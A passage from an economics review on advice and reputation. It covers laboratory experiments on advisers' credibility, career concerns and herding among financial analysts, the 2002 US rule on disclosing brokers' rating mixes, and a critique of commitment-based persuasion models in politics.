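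Advisers' reputations also carried over to new groups, where investors could see their records and responded less to those who had given more bad advice.

| Times the adviser had given the first group bad advice | Average number of the new group's five investors who invested when told to |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 |
| Once | 3.83 |
| Twice or more | 2.92 |

Reckless advisers might have stayed reckless with the new group, so Cooper and colleagues looked at advisers who had given bad advice because the computer happened to send them falsely favorable signals. New groups trusted these unlucky advisers less too. This is some of the clearest evidence that a bad record by itself reduces trust, whatever the adviser's intentions.

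Why trust falls is less clear. An investor loses money if she invests and the others stay out, so she may ignore advice she thinks is honest because she expects the others to ignore it. In another treatment, investors saw the adviser's signal themselves, so they had nothing to learn from the recommendation. An average of 4.00 of the five investors still invested when told to, compared with 4.01 in the baseline. Much of the advisers' influence therefore came from coordinating the group, a role that a seller facing one buyer at a time does not have.

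Caution seems to have been profitable. Cooper and colleagues ran sessions in which a computer recommended investing whenever the signal was at least 1. Investors knew that the adviser did not control the advice, but did not know the rule. They followed the advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the baseline. After adjusting for luck, advisers earned no more than when they chose the recommendations themselves, and investors earned 6.91 on average, less than the 7 they would have had by never investing. Some of the lower trust may have been a reaction to the use of a computer rather than to the bolder recommendations.

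More accurate signals helped both sides. When signals were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, advisers earned 6.13 on average instead of 4.74, and the gain was larger than the fall in errors alone could explain. Showing investors the adviser's signal after each period had no significant effect, although in theory it lets them stop punishing honest mistakes.

### Forecasters and their careers

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a forecaster may hide what she knows to look skilled. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this in the laboratory, varying how uncertain the outcome was beforehand. Misreporting was common even where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium. Wilson and Vespa's pairs likewise did not reliably play an honest equilibrium when one existed.

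Financial analysts face a similar evaluation throughout their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. The theory predicts this for someone whose skill is still in doubt, but new analysts may also have less information of their own and so have good reason to rely on other people's. The data can't fully separate the two explanations.

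Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked whether analysts' careers reward accuracy or optimism. They followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000, and counted a move to a more prestigious firm as a success. Accurate analysts were more likely to make such a move. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts who covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell. The same was true across the profession during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

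These are correlations, and optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers valued. But it is hard to see why those qualities would matter most when the employer had shares to sell. The simplest explanation is that brokerages rewarded analysts for promoting stocks. In most models of advice, the sender needs a good reputation with the people being advised, but an analyst's next job depends on an employer, who may profit when investors are too optimistic.

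### When brokers had to publish their mix of ratings

Since 2002, US brokers have had to disclose what share of their ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell". Investors can use this to judge how much a "buy" means. Suppose 30 of every 100 stocks deserve a "buy" and a broker always gives those 30 one. If the broker rates 60 stocks "buy", half of those ratings are deserved, compared with 71% if it rates only 42 "buy".

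After the rule took effect, "buy" ratings fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and prices responded more to each one. In *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, Barber and colleagues (2006) also found that upgrades to "buy" were followed by better returns if they came from brokers who gave few such ratings, and that downgrades were more informative if they came from brokers who gave many. Under Bayes' rule, investors who see the published shares should likewise give more weight to the ratings a broker rarely gives.

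Whether disclosure caused the change is much less clear. The share of "buy" ratings had been falling since the middle of 2000, when the stock market was also falling, and Barber and colleagues attribute only part of the decline to the rule. In 2003, a legal settlement also required the largest investment banks to separate their research from their banking business. The disclosure rule applied across the industry, so there was no comparable group of unaffected brokers.

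Kadan and colleagues (2009) studied the combined effects of these reforms in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. Favorable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavorable ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative. Many brokers had also switched from a five-point scale to a three-point one. Stocks that barely missed a "buy" were now grouped with much weaker stocks under "hold", so a "hold" was a less negative signal than before.

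The stronger price response suggests that investors believed brokers dropped their weaker "buy" recommendations first. A broker could have met any target for the published share of "buy" ratings by dropping some at random, which would have made the remaining ones no more convincing. Luo and Wolitzky's theory would justify the investors' belief if brokers at least slightly preferred to recommend better stocks. But investors also find out how their purchases performed, so the evidence doesn't show that a record of messages would have been enough without that feedback.

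### Do commitment models explain political persuasion?

There is less evidence from politics, where the theory of persuasion is often meant to apply. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, reviews five reasons why a rational person might listen to someone who wants to influence her. Some messages may be easier to send for people with good news, the two may share some aims, or she may be able to check the claim. The speaker may also care about a reputation for competence or honesty, or be able to commit to a rule for what to say.

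Little finds that the first four ideas are easy to apply to political examples. Models of the fifth have become very popular, but Little judges their insights to be "primarily technical" and a poor fit for most of the findings on campaigns, partisan media and lobbying. Little also notes that searches for Bayesian persuasion turn up almost only theory, while searches for cheap talk and costly signaling turn up many empirical papers.

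Defenders of commitment models can reply that the commitment payoff is useful even if nobody can commit, because it shows how much influence a campaign or lobbyist loses for lack of credibility. This is a fair defense of the models as a benchmark, but those who make it concede Little's point about explanation.

Luo and Wolitzky, and Mathevet and colleagues, show that reputation can take the place of commitment under conditions that include a very patient sender and an informative record. The experiments are a reason for caution in extending this result to politics. Wilson and Vespa's pairs got perfect feedback after every round but rarely reached an honest equilibrium unless they could talk or make transfers. Many of Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers trusted a sender most just before the lie. These subjects were students playing for small sums, and professionals may do better. But voters often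 get much poorer feedback than the students did, and a candidate in a last campaign doesn't need to protect a reputation for a later election.

Lobbying is a more promising case, because lobbyists often return to the same politicians. Little does not rule out assuming commitment, but to justify that assumption for a particular lobbyist, a researcher would need to show what politicians can learn about the lobbyist's past advice and that they listen less after finding it misleading.
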